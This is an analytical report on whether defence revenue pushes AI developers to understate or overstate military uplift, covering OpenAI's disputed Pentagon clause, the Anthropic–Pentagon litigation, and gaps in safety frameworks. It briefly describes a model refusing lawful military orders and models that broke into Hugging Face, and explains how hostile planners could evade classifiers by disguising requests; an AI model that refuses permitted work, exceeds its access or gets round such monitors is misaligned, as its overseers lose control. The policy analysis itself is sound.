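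The signatures of 6 February show that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003, but not that this version contained the clause. An official could have sent the wrong file, and the lawyer might have repeated what the Pentagon said at first. But the clause would embarrass both organisations that deny it, and the lawyer withdrew the confirmation only after OpenAI had heard about the document. OpenAI's account seems somewhat more likely, because it is specific and the signed text could easily disprove it. The Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing that text.

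OpenAI's public statement of 28 February fits its denial. The company wrote that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to enhance performance on national security work". But a developer could honour that promise and still supply a model that rarely refuses, because classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, could block the forbidden uses instead. OpenAI said it would run and update such classifiers itself. The model's refusal rate alone therefore can't show how safe a military system is, so an assessor would need to test the model together with its classifiers.

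OpenAI also claimed that other developers had weakened or removed their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. But the blogger thezvi, drawing partly on private sources, writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's Claude Gov still refused some requests, that classifiers could block or flag others, and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor what users asked. The refusals in the court record lend this account some support, though some or all of them may date from before Anthropic built Claude Gov.

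A military customer who asks for a model that refuses as little as possible is asking for something close to the version OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Do access controls solve the problem?

A developer could reply that it does no harm to treat the same score as both a selling point and a hazard, as long as the developer controls who gets the model. It would sell to approved users and keep hostile ones out, providing a real benefit while the danger stayed hypothetical. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in its action plan for cybersecurity. It argues that criminals will use whatever tools they can find, so the best way to reduce the national risk is to equip trusted defenders faster than adversaries can adapt.

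One example is GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI's model for cybersecurity work. In April 2026, OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so they could be vetted and sign up for access, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

The reply is strong where the developer runs the model on servers it controls, because it can check who its customers are, monitor what they do and cut them off. Anthropic demonstrated this last power in June 2026, when it turned off two models for every customer. In the worked example, perfect access control would keep every hostile army and armed group from using the model, so only the customer's row of the table would matter.

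Access controls change the chance that a hostile user gets the model, but not what that user could do with it. A developer who thinks hostile access is unlikely can be tempted to skip estimating what a hostile user could do. The two estimates are also easy to confuse in a safety report, since "this model poses little risk" could mean that the model is weak or that the access controls are good. The developer who profits from the sale usually judges the access controls as well, so the conflict of interest applies to that judgment too.

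Someone also has to decide which users are safe, and the decision depends on politics as well as danger. Axios reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was testing Anthropic's Mythos model even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI's deal was more restrictive after changes in March, requiring a new agreement before the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, could use its services.

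Approving a user doesn't determine what they will do with the model. OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under its contract, because they run only in the cloud and such weapons would need a model on board. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* objects that a drone could receive targeting decisions from a server over a data link, with no human involved. The objection seems right, though an enemy could jam the link, which would make such a weapon less attractive. OpenAI can also use its classifiers to look for requests for targeting decisions, which it could not easily do with a model on board a drone.

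A developer may know little about how the military uses its products. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

#### Theft

Access controls also fail if someone steals the model. A model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who copies the file and has suitable computers can run the model without vetting or classifiers, and can retrain it to refuse fewer requests. A thief who stole a version that already refuses very little would not need to retrain it.

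Military sales do not necessarily make model theft more likely. A classified network is usually harder to reach than an ordinary company's systems, and OpenAI's cloud-only rule keeps its weights off drones and other equipment that an enemy could capture. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes severe harm from the storage of a model among the risks it covers. However, a model known to help an army plan faster is a more tempting target for a rival army. That rival is also the thief best able to use it, since the largest models need expensive hardware that a small armed group would struggle to run. The table's rows for a hostile army, which include the 60% figure that appears in the sales document, are therefore more relevant to a stolen model than the rows for an armed group.

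#### Shared models and public versions

A hostile user may not need to steal anything if a public product has the same skill as the one a military buys. Under its "commercial-first" policy for AI, the Pentagon prefers to buy what companies already sell rather than commission something unique. In August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal that gives Pentagon staff access to AI (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are also available to the public. The versions on the portal may differ from the public ones in settings and security, but a developer would have little reason to train a separate large model for each group of customers.

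Skills can therefore move between military and civilian products. The contracts' phrase about refining "frontier AI models" could refer to military copies or to the general models behind all of a developer's products. If a developer uses its military training data only in a separate copy, the public version won't learn from that data. But if the developer uses what it has learned to improve the general model, some of the benefit could reach all users, including hostile ones.

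Keeping the military data separate would solve only part of the problem, because much of the skill isn't specifically military. A model that can schedule 200 delivery trucks, find alternative routes when a bridge closes and spot the weak point in a timetable has many of the abilities a military staff needs to move a brigade. A developer would improve these abilities for its business customers even if it had never signed a military contract.

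For the public version, developers rely largely on refusals and classifiers, which can stop people from using a skill but leave it in the model. They work best when a dangerous request looks different from an innocent one. A question about how to make nerve gas is fairly easy to recognise, but a hostile planner can call soldiers "staff", ammunition "cargo" and the front line "the delivery zone". Security research has a similar difficulty, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

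A classifier strict enough to stop a military planner posing as a civilian would also block many haulage firms and disaster relief agencies. A developer can vet the few organisations that want a specialised cyber model, but vetting everyone who pays for a chatbot would be much harder.

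## Does defence revenue push a developer to understate or overstate military uplift?

If a safeguard against hostile military planners also blocks haulage firms, the developer loses money, so it has a commercial reason to conclude that its model doesn't need the safeguard. It also has a reason to describe the model as powerful, because it can earn more from military customers if the model looks more capable. Commercial interests can therefore lead a developer to understate or overstate military uplift. They can also affect whether anyone assesses uplift at all, and what the developer does afterwards.

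### Four possible effects

A developer might understate uplift to protect the general release of its model. If a test puts the model above a capability threshold, the developer has to delay it, restrict it or pay for safeguards, and meanwhile loses sales to ordinary customers. Without falsifying any results, testers could compare the model with chatbots released a month earlier, recruit novices rather than engineers, or give participants too little time to learn to use it. They could defend each choice, and each would tend to lower the measured uplift.

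A developer may also be tempted to overstate uplift, because a government is more likely to buy from, consult or protect a company whose product looks decisive in war. Overstatement could lead an army to rely on a tool that fails in the field, or persuade a rival state to speed up its own programme, even though a developer that exaggerates a danger should also add more safeguards than it needs. And if the danger turns out to be smaller than the developer claimed, people will be slower to believe the next warning.

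A developer can avoid the question of military uplift by not testing for it, and then truthfully tell the public that it has found no evidence of dangerous uplift. Its sales staff can still show the model's military capabilities to buyers, because a sales demonstration doesn't have to measure what a hostile user would gain.

Even a developer that measures uplift accurately can weaken its response to the result. It might choose a weaker safeguard than the result warrants, rewrite the threshold, or make an exception for a large customer.

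The same developer can overstate military uplift in sales pitches and understate it in safety reports, because the two have different audiences. These errors do not cancel out, since buyers act on the pitches and the public acts on the reports.

### A simple payoff model

The incentives are easier to compare with a small model of what a developer earns in the year after it finishes a new AI system:

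payoff = defence income + commercial income − (chance of being caught × cost of being caught)

A developer earns more from defence the more useful it shows its system to be to military buyers. Its commercial income falls if its safety report puts the system above a threshold. The developer could also face fines, lawsuits and lost customers if outsiders discover that it misled them.

Suppose a developer sells $40 billion of AI services a year to commercial customers. Its new system scores 60 out of 100 for military uplift, and the developer's framework requires extra safeguards at 50. (Real frameworks mostly lack such a threshold for conventional weapons.) Each point the developer demonstrates to the military brings in $4 million, so an honest demonstration earns $240 million, or 0.6% of its revenue. The system will bring in $8 billion from commercial customers if it is released on time, but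 $6 billion if adding safeguards delays release by three months. Being caught misstating the system's uplift would cost the developer $6 billion.

All of these numbers are invented, including the chances of being caught in the table. Money is in millions of dollars.

| What the developer does | Score shown to buyers | Score in safety report | Defence income | Commercial income | Chance of being caught | Payoff |
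|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 60 | 60 | 240 | 6,000 | 0% | 6,240 |
| Overstates to everyone | 80 | 80 | 320 | 6,000 | 2% | 6,200 |
| Understates to everyone | 45 | 45 | 180 | 8,000 | 10% | 7,580 |
| Claims much to buyers, little in the safety report | 80 | 45 | 320 | 8,000 | 11% | 7,660 |
| Reports honestly but adds weak safeguards | 60 | 60 | 240 | 7,800 | 5% | 7,740 |
| Never tests for the hazard | 60 | None | 240 | 8,000 | 1% | 8,180 |

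Reporting uplift honestly costs this developer $2 billion in commercial income, more than eight times what it earns from defence. If it understates uplift to everyone, it loses $60 million of defence income but avoids the delay, and ends up $1.34 billion better off than if it had been honest. Understating remains more profitable until the chance of being caught reaches about 32%.

The developer does slightly better still if it gives buyers a high score and the public a low one. But this adds only $140 million in defence income, compared with the $6 billion at risk. If the contradiction raised the chance of being caught by more than about 2.3 percentage points, the developer would do better to give everyone the low score. Secrecy makes the contradiction harder to detect, because outsiders cannot compare a safety report with a sales document that the government has redacted. The freedom to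 choose a baseline also helps the developer, because two scores measured against different baselines can both be accurate.

Not testing does best, but that result depends on the assumed 1% chance of being caught. The chance is set low because a developer that never tests makes no false statement for anyone to expose. If a regulator could demand a list of skipped tests, 1% would be too low.

Larger defence income changes the balance. Suppose military buyers also read the safety report, so the developer must give everyone the same score. Ignoring the chance of being caught, it would prefer a score of 80 to one of 45 only if each point brought in more than about $57 million. At that price, an honest demonstration would earn $3.4 billion, or roughly 8% of the company's revenue. When government sales are below 1% of revenue, as at Anthropic, the commercial loss matters more. SpaceX's government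 sales are well above 8%, but mostly because of its rockets and satellites.

But crossing a threshold doesn't always lose a developer money. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber at its highest level of danger and still sold it to vetted customers. If such customers paid an extra $2 billion for a system that the public could not have, the developer in the example would lose nothing by crossing the threshold and would have a reason to report the higher score.

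The model also leaves out government goodwill. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections. In the example, losing 1% of the $40 billion in commercial sales would cost $400 million, more than the entire defence income. A developer could therefore try hard to please the government even if defence sales bring in very little.

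A developer also has a selfish reason to be honest, because it could suffer from a disaster its own model caused. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, and the victims would bear any losses beyond that. Fear of disaster therefore gives the developer less incentive to be honest than the full harm would justify.

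### Anthropic's refusal

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause bars suppliers from restricting uses that the law allows. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts its history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling on Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

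Pentagon officials had already asked Anthropic for similar terms in autumn 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI portal. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms already allowed Pentagon users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, so it was not refusing military work in general.

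Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

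Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws.

#### The argument over control

The Pentagon's main argument was about reliability. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hegseth argued Anthropic's safety restrictions could compromise military operations. Soldiers may die if a model refuses a lawful order during a battle.

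Officials also objected to giving a company a say in military decisions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had discussed exceptions to the two limits at a meeting in December 2025. The Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to request one. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably dislike having to call a supplier in an emergency.

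Amodei replied that the limits came from what Anthropic knew about its models' capabilities and failures, and did not imply doubt about the military's expertise. He said Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that AI could now do things that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was not a sufficient limit. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

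Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it could not shut Claude down during an operation. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has a copy of the model, Anthropic cannot change it or see what users ask. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. This contradicts the blogger thezvi's account that Anthropic's engineers could monitor Claude Gov's users.

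But Anthropic also trains some limits into its models before delivery, so a model can refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. This is the Pentagon's best point, though its evidence of actual refusals was weaker. The incident that government lawyers repeatedly cited involved the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government to resolve it.

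#### The rulings

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designations, to say they were "very close" to a deal. It is hard to see why he would want a deal with a company he believed might sabotage his systems. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose such broad penalties.

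On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other designation, which involves a different law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the opinion (listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse), whereas the law before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.

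The majority held that this second law does not require a bad motive. It said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the question was what the company did, not why (myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

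The judges also disagreed about an incident in which an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about the use of Claude during a military operation. The D.C. Circuit's majority treated this as a dispute over whether the contract allowed the operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. Lin found that the record did not show what the executive's concern was, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designations that he had no objection.

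The practical reach of the D.C. Circuit's ruling is uncertain. By 19 October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

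The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant few such requests.

#### What the dispute shows about uplift

The two sides disagreed about which uses Anthropic could forbid, not about how much Claude would help an army. The case is good evidence that a military customer may punish a developer for restricting use, but it does not show that anyone distorted an assessment of uplift.

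Defence revenue is most relevant to the temptation to weaken a response. Anthropic told the court that it could lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by "multiple billions". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the yearly value of its Pentagon contract. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it.

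Anthropic had an obvious reason to give the court a large estimate of its losses, and Lin's temporary order of 26 March limited the damage. The company has since said the designation did cost it billions, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out that this is its own estimate, not a court award. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On 19 November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering.

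Other developers could still conclude from the case that restrictions are expensive. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared being treated the same way, without prior findings or process. A developer worried about losing its customers might drop a restriction before the Pentagon asks, and outsiders would never hear about it.

Anthropic's behaviour doesn't fit the payoff model well. If the company believed Hegseth's threat, the model predicts that it would have accepted his terms. Anthropic said that giving up the limits would erode the purpose for which it was founded, and people sometimes give up money for a principle. Michael suspected a commercial motive and wrote that Anthropic was using the negotiations for its own public relations. A reputation for caution may attract customers and staff. Either motive, or both, could explain the refusal.

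Amodei also told a major customer that his product was not good enough for autonomous weapons, one of the uses the customer had in mind. A developer trying to overstate its military usefulness would be unlikely to do that. But this was only one use, and a company could still overstate how useful its product is for others.

The Pentagon can influence which judgments prevail through its choice of suppliers, even if no developer changes its mind. Suppose four developers assess their models honestly, and one decides that a military use is too dangerous. If the Pentagon drops that developer and buys from the other three, the military will hear only from suppliers who see no problem. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests how easily this could happen.

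The Pentagon's complaints may also go beyond the two limits in the court case. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prevented the Pentagon from using the company's software for battlefield management or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This seems to conflict with Lin's finding that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions. Michael may have meant Anthropic's standard terms rather than those it offered in the negotiations.

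### Did Anthropic overstate the power of Mythos?

On 7 April 2026, about a month after the designations, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several government agencies, and it later gave government partners access. It also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration, and Anthropic called the talks "productive and constructive".

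The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" in May because it could find and patch security flaws. The Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the model's strong cyber capabilities had given the company another way to reach the government.

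This order of events is what one would expect if a developer could win back a government by announcing a dangerous capability. Anthropic had lost its defence contracts, and the free help suggests that it valued goodwill more than immediate income. But officials would have reacted in much the same way to an accurate description of Mythos, so their reaction shows that Anthropic could gain from overstatement without showing that it overstated anything.

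It is also unclear whether the announcement caused the talks. Anthropic had briefed officials privately beforehand, and Hegseth was impressed by Claude's capabilities in February, before the public had heard of Mythos.

Exaggeration would also have been risky, because expert customers can check a developer's claims. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operational use, it and the cloud providers run their own evaluations without Anthropic's supervision, comparing the model's answers with baselines and human responses. In cybersecurity, an agency can give a model some software and see whether it finds a real flaw. Military planning is harder to check, since a plan that impresses officers in an exercise may fail against a real enemy. Any overstatement of uplift to governments is therefore probably more likely to go undetected in planning than in cybersecurity.

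The temporary export restrictions in June showed another risk of looking powerful. If the Department of Commerce imposed them because it thought Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were dangerous, then Anthropic lost commercial sales because of a reputation for dangerous capabilities that had helped it gain access to officials in Washington two months earlier. A developer therefore has reasons both to impress officials and to avoid alarming them.

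The restrictions don't show whether Anthropic had exaggerated, either. A government might restrict a model because it believed an inflated claim, because it had confirmed an accurate one, or for reasons unrelated to the model's capabilities.

### What evidence would separate the four effects?

To check for understatement, an independent team would need to repeat the developer's test on the same model, with the same users and baseline. A single higher result could be due to chance, since uplift studies often have few participants. If outside teams kept finding more uplift than developers did, and the gap was widest near a threshold, bias would be a better explanation than chance.

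Statisticians could also look for results that cluster just below a threshold. If developers published 20 scores between 45 and 55, and 17 of them fell below a threshold of 50, readers would have reason to wonder whether testers had stopped adjusting the test once it gave a convenient answer. This check needs numerical thresholds, but OpenAI makes a holistic judgment about whether a threshold has been crossed.

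The most useful check for overstatement is to compare a developer's claims to buyers with the buyers' own test results. The Pentagon has such results for Claude, but the administrative record in Lin's case does not even discuss the department's ability to test the models. Dates would also help, because if a developer's claims grew shortly before a contract award while independent scores stayed flat, the contract would be a more likely cause than improvement in the model.

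When a developer doesn't run a test, there is no result to check, so investigators would have to compare what its sales staff demonstrate with what its safety staff test. A developer that shows generals its model can plan an air raid, but has never measured whether the model would help a hostile army plan one, needs to explain why. A dated list of the tests it considered and rejected, with its reasons, would show whether the explanation came before or after the decision.

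To detect a weakened response, an outsider would need the test result, the policy in force on the day of the result, and the safeguards the developer then applied. Developers often revise their policies, so a model could comply with the policy in force at its release but not with the one in force when the company tested it.

| Effect | Relevant public evidence | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
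| Understating uplift | OpenAI did not rate the models that broke into Hugging Face as Critical, though several experts thought they qualified | OpenAI had more information than the experts |
| Overstating uplift | Anthropic announced Mythos shortly before its White House talks | The model may have been as capable as Anthropic claimed |
| Not testing | Anthropic chose not to evaluate models for weapons research for now | The company considers AI research easier to assess |
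| Weakening the response | A disputed Pentagon document asked OpenAI for minimal refusal rates | OpenAI says it rejected the clause |

None of this evidence isolates the effect of defence revenue. The Hugging Face decision, for instance, could reflect pressure from commercial sales or an honest disagreement.

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts in March 2026 while OpenAI and Google kept theirs, which provides a rough natural experiment. A researcher could compare how all three companies assessed military uplift before and after that date. If defence revenue had been distorting Anthropic's assessments, they should have changed relative to its competitors'.

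The experiment would be weak. It would cover only three companies, and each released new models during the year, so a change in the assessments might reflect a change in the models. Anthropic also revised its safety policy several times. Even after losing the contracts, it had reason to please the government, because it was preparing to sell shares and trying to get the designation lifted.

Internal documents would be more informative. Months of emails between Amodei and Michael came out in Anthropic's lawsuit, but they concern contract terms and show little about how Anthropic's staff measured uplift. If a court examined a disputed threshold decision, it could order the developer to produce drafts of its safety report, and readers could see whether anyone had changed the conclusion after hearing from the sales team.

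## Do commercial incentives explain why safety frameworks lack conventional-weapons thresholds?

The developer in the payoff model had to add safeguards once its system scored 50 for military uplift. None of eight leading AI developers has set itself a similar rule for missiles, drones, explosives or other conventional weapons. The gap is convenient for companies that sell to the Pentagon, since their models have no threshold to cross, but it could still have another cause.

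### Which weapons the frameworks cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a frontier safety framework. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.) The table covers eight of them. "CBRN" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a "misaligned" AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

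| Company | Version | Domains with thresholds | Nearest cover for conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | None |
| Anthropic | 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Names weapons development as a field of automated research, but does not test for it |
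| Google DeepMind | 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | None |
| Meta | 2 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | None |
| xAI | 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; loss of control | None |
| Amazon | 2025 | CBRN; cyberattacks; automated AI research | None |
| Microsoft | 2025 | CBRN; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | None |
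| NVIDIA | 2025 | CBRN; cyberattacks; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | None |

xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA may have revised their frameworks since the 2025 versions shown. Google's entry combines the domains in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of version 3.0, with a change described in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, which merged misalignment with AI research.

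The general aims of these policies are often broad enough to include conventional weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is meant to address "severe risks" from the "high-impact capabilities" of AI models, and the ability to design better missiles is arguably one of these. But the policies' lists of domains leave such weapons out. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, defines catastrophic outcomes only for the three domains it covers.

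Safety frameworks are more likely to partly cover explosives than other conventional weapons, because governments often group explosives with CBRN weapons. But in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI does not ask for tests of whether its models can help develop high-yield explosives or lethal autonomous weapons. They compared OpenAI's policy with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. One category includes weapon development, and OpenAI's policy covers only part of it.

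Anthropic comes closest to a conventional-weapons threshold. It wants extra safeguards for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Weapons development is one of its four examples. But Anthropic will consider the threshold met only if its models could replace its own research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automated AI research. A model that excelled at missile design but was mediocre at AI research would not qualify. Neither would a model that helped a militia build a better drone, because that task is far below the work of a large team of leading researchers.

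Anthropic's weapons thresholds have become narrower in one respect. An earlier version of its policy required stronger protections for models that could help develop any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The July 2026 thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons.

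The companies ban making weapons in their usage policies, which set out what customers may not do and are separate from their safety frameworks. OpenAI kept a ban on using its technology for weapons when it dropped its wider ban on military use in 2024. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that Anthropic revised its usage policy with effect from 12 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that the changes seem to clarify Anthropic's position on using Claude to develop weapons. The Pentagon's Emil Michael may have been referring to this policy when he complained about Anthropic's terms eight days later.

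A ban on weapons in a usage policy doesn't require the developer to find out how much its model could help someone who ignores the ban. The developer can also agree to different terms with a customer it trusts, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. So the bans show that developers regard weapons as a misuse of their products, but they don't substitute for a threshold.

### Are conventional weapons deadly enough?

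OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic generally reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons applies to those that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

A missile or a truck bomb rarely does damage on either scale. An infectious disease spreads by itself, so one successful attacker could kill people on every continent, whereas an armed group has to build, move and fire every missile it uses. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that it deals with many lesser harms in other ways. That is a sensible reason for a safety team with limited time to start with diseases.

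But conventional weapons have killed most of the people who die in modern wars, through many small attacks. Suppose an armed group launches 500 drones a month and 20% of them hit their target. With navigation software written by an AI model, 40% do. If each hit kills or gravely injures two people, the model's contribution is:

extra casualties = 500 × (0.40 − 0.20) × 2 = 200 a month

That is 2,400 people a year, enough to count as "thousands". The figures are invented, but they show that the answer depends on whether an assessor counts a single attack or a whole campaign.

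OpenAI also requires that the harm be immediate, or inevitable because it has no feasible remedy, which might exclude the campaign. The drone group's victims would accumulate over months, and its enemy could respond with nets and jammers. But OpenAI does not apply this criterion very rigorously to cybersecurity. Its High threshold there is based partly on the danger that AI could automate existing kinds of attack and increase their number, and that harm also accumulates and can be reduced by defenders. OpenAI could treat drone attacks the same way.

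Severity explains even less at Anthropic. The company already counts fast progress in weapons development as a possible threat to the balance of power, and it says it tests only AI research because that is easier to assess.

### Do models add enough to matter?

A deadly weapon would not need a threshold if AI models gave little help in making it, and there is a good case that this is true of conventional weapons. Armies have engineers with more missile expertise than any chatbot can offer, and anyone can read about explosives in old manuals. For most conventional weapons, the hard part is getting propellant, machine tools and a place to test, none of which a model can supply. OpenAI's criteria reflect this reasoning by requiring a tracked risk to be "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the outcome with the tools of, say, 2021.

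This criterion is easier to meet than it first appears, because OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if people could not previously have achieved it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". If a model let twenty people guide drones as accurately as only an army could in 2021, or for a tenth of the price, the outcome would seem to qualify even though the weapon already existed. Software is also a larger part of a drone than of a truck bomb, so a model that writes good software could make more difference to drones.

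Few people have tried to answer publicly whether current models give such help, because most uplift studies concern biology. Anthropic's own words give some reason to doubt that the help is negligible. The company told investors in October 2026 that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to malicious actors developing "chemical, biological, or other dangerous weapons", according to Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was quoting a public filing. "Other dangerous weapons" could refer to nuclear weapons, or lawyers may have added it because they prefer broad warnings, so it is weak evidence about missiles. Still, a company that had tested its models on conventional weapons and found no such help could have written a narrower warning.

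### Secrecy and arms control

A developer may also lack the facts it needs to test whether a model helps with conventional weapons. Governments often keep secret how a missile performs with a heavier warhead or which radio frequencies a jammer covers. Without such facts, a tester can't tell whether a model's answer is right. Publishing the test might also reveal secret information.

OpenAI made a similar argument about nuclear weapons, but it still put nuclear and radiological weapons on a second list of "research categories", which are risks that it studies but does not yet track closely. It also promised to heighten safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model gained the relevant capability. Conventional weapons are on neither list. OpenAI could have treated them the same way if secrecy had been the only obstacle, and this is the best evidence that secrecy does not explain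 the lack of conventional-weapons thresholds.

Companies have also worked with agencies that hold secrets. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, built a classifier that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. Pentagon suppliers are in an even better position to test their models for conventional-weapons uplift, because their contracts provide for military test problems and some of their engineers have security clearances. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish the full results, and perhaps to let a government laboratory run the tests.

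Companies might also reasonably omit conventional-weapons thresholds and leave the matter to governments, which have inspectors and police. Governments already license explosives, restrict exports of missile parts and watch for suspicious purchases. If an armed group has a perfect design but can't buy the propellant, a chatbot's refusal to help adds little protection.

Existing law cannot explain why developers leave out conventional weapons, because the domains they cover most often are also regulated. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and hacking is a crime almost everywhere. Arms control is also weakest for small drones, whose motors, cameras and batteries are sold in ordinary shops. A company might argue that the law works better for missiles than for diseases, which need no rare materials. That is plausible, but it would justify leaving out missiles, not software.

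### Following the researchers

AI companies may never have decided to exclude conventional weapons from their safety frameworks. When they wrote their first safety policies, biosecurity and cybersecurity researchers could already offer them threat models, experts to consult and some early tests. Nobody had done as much work on AI and conventional weapons such as artillery, so a company in a hurry would have built its policy on the biosecurity and cybersecurity research that already existed.

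The similarity of the frameworks supports this account. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria and that some of its reporting follows Anthropic's. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* described an emerging consensus on CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour. A new company that copies this consensus would also lack thresholds for conventional weapons.

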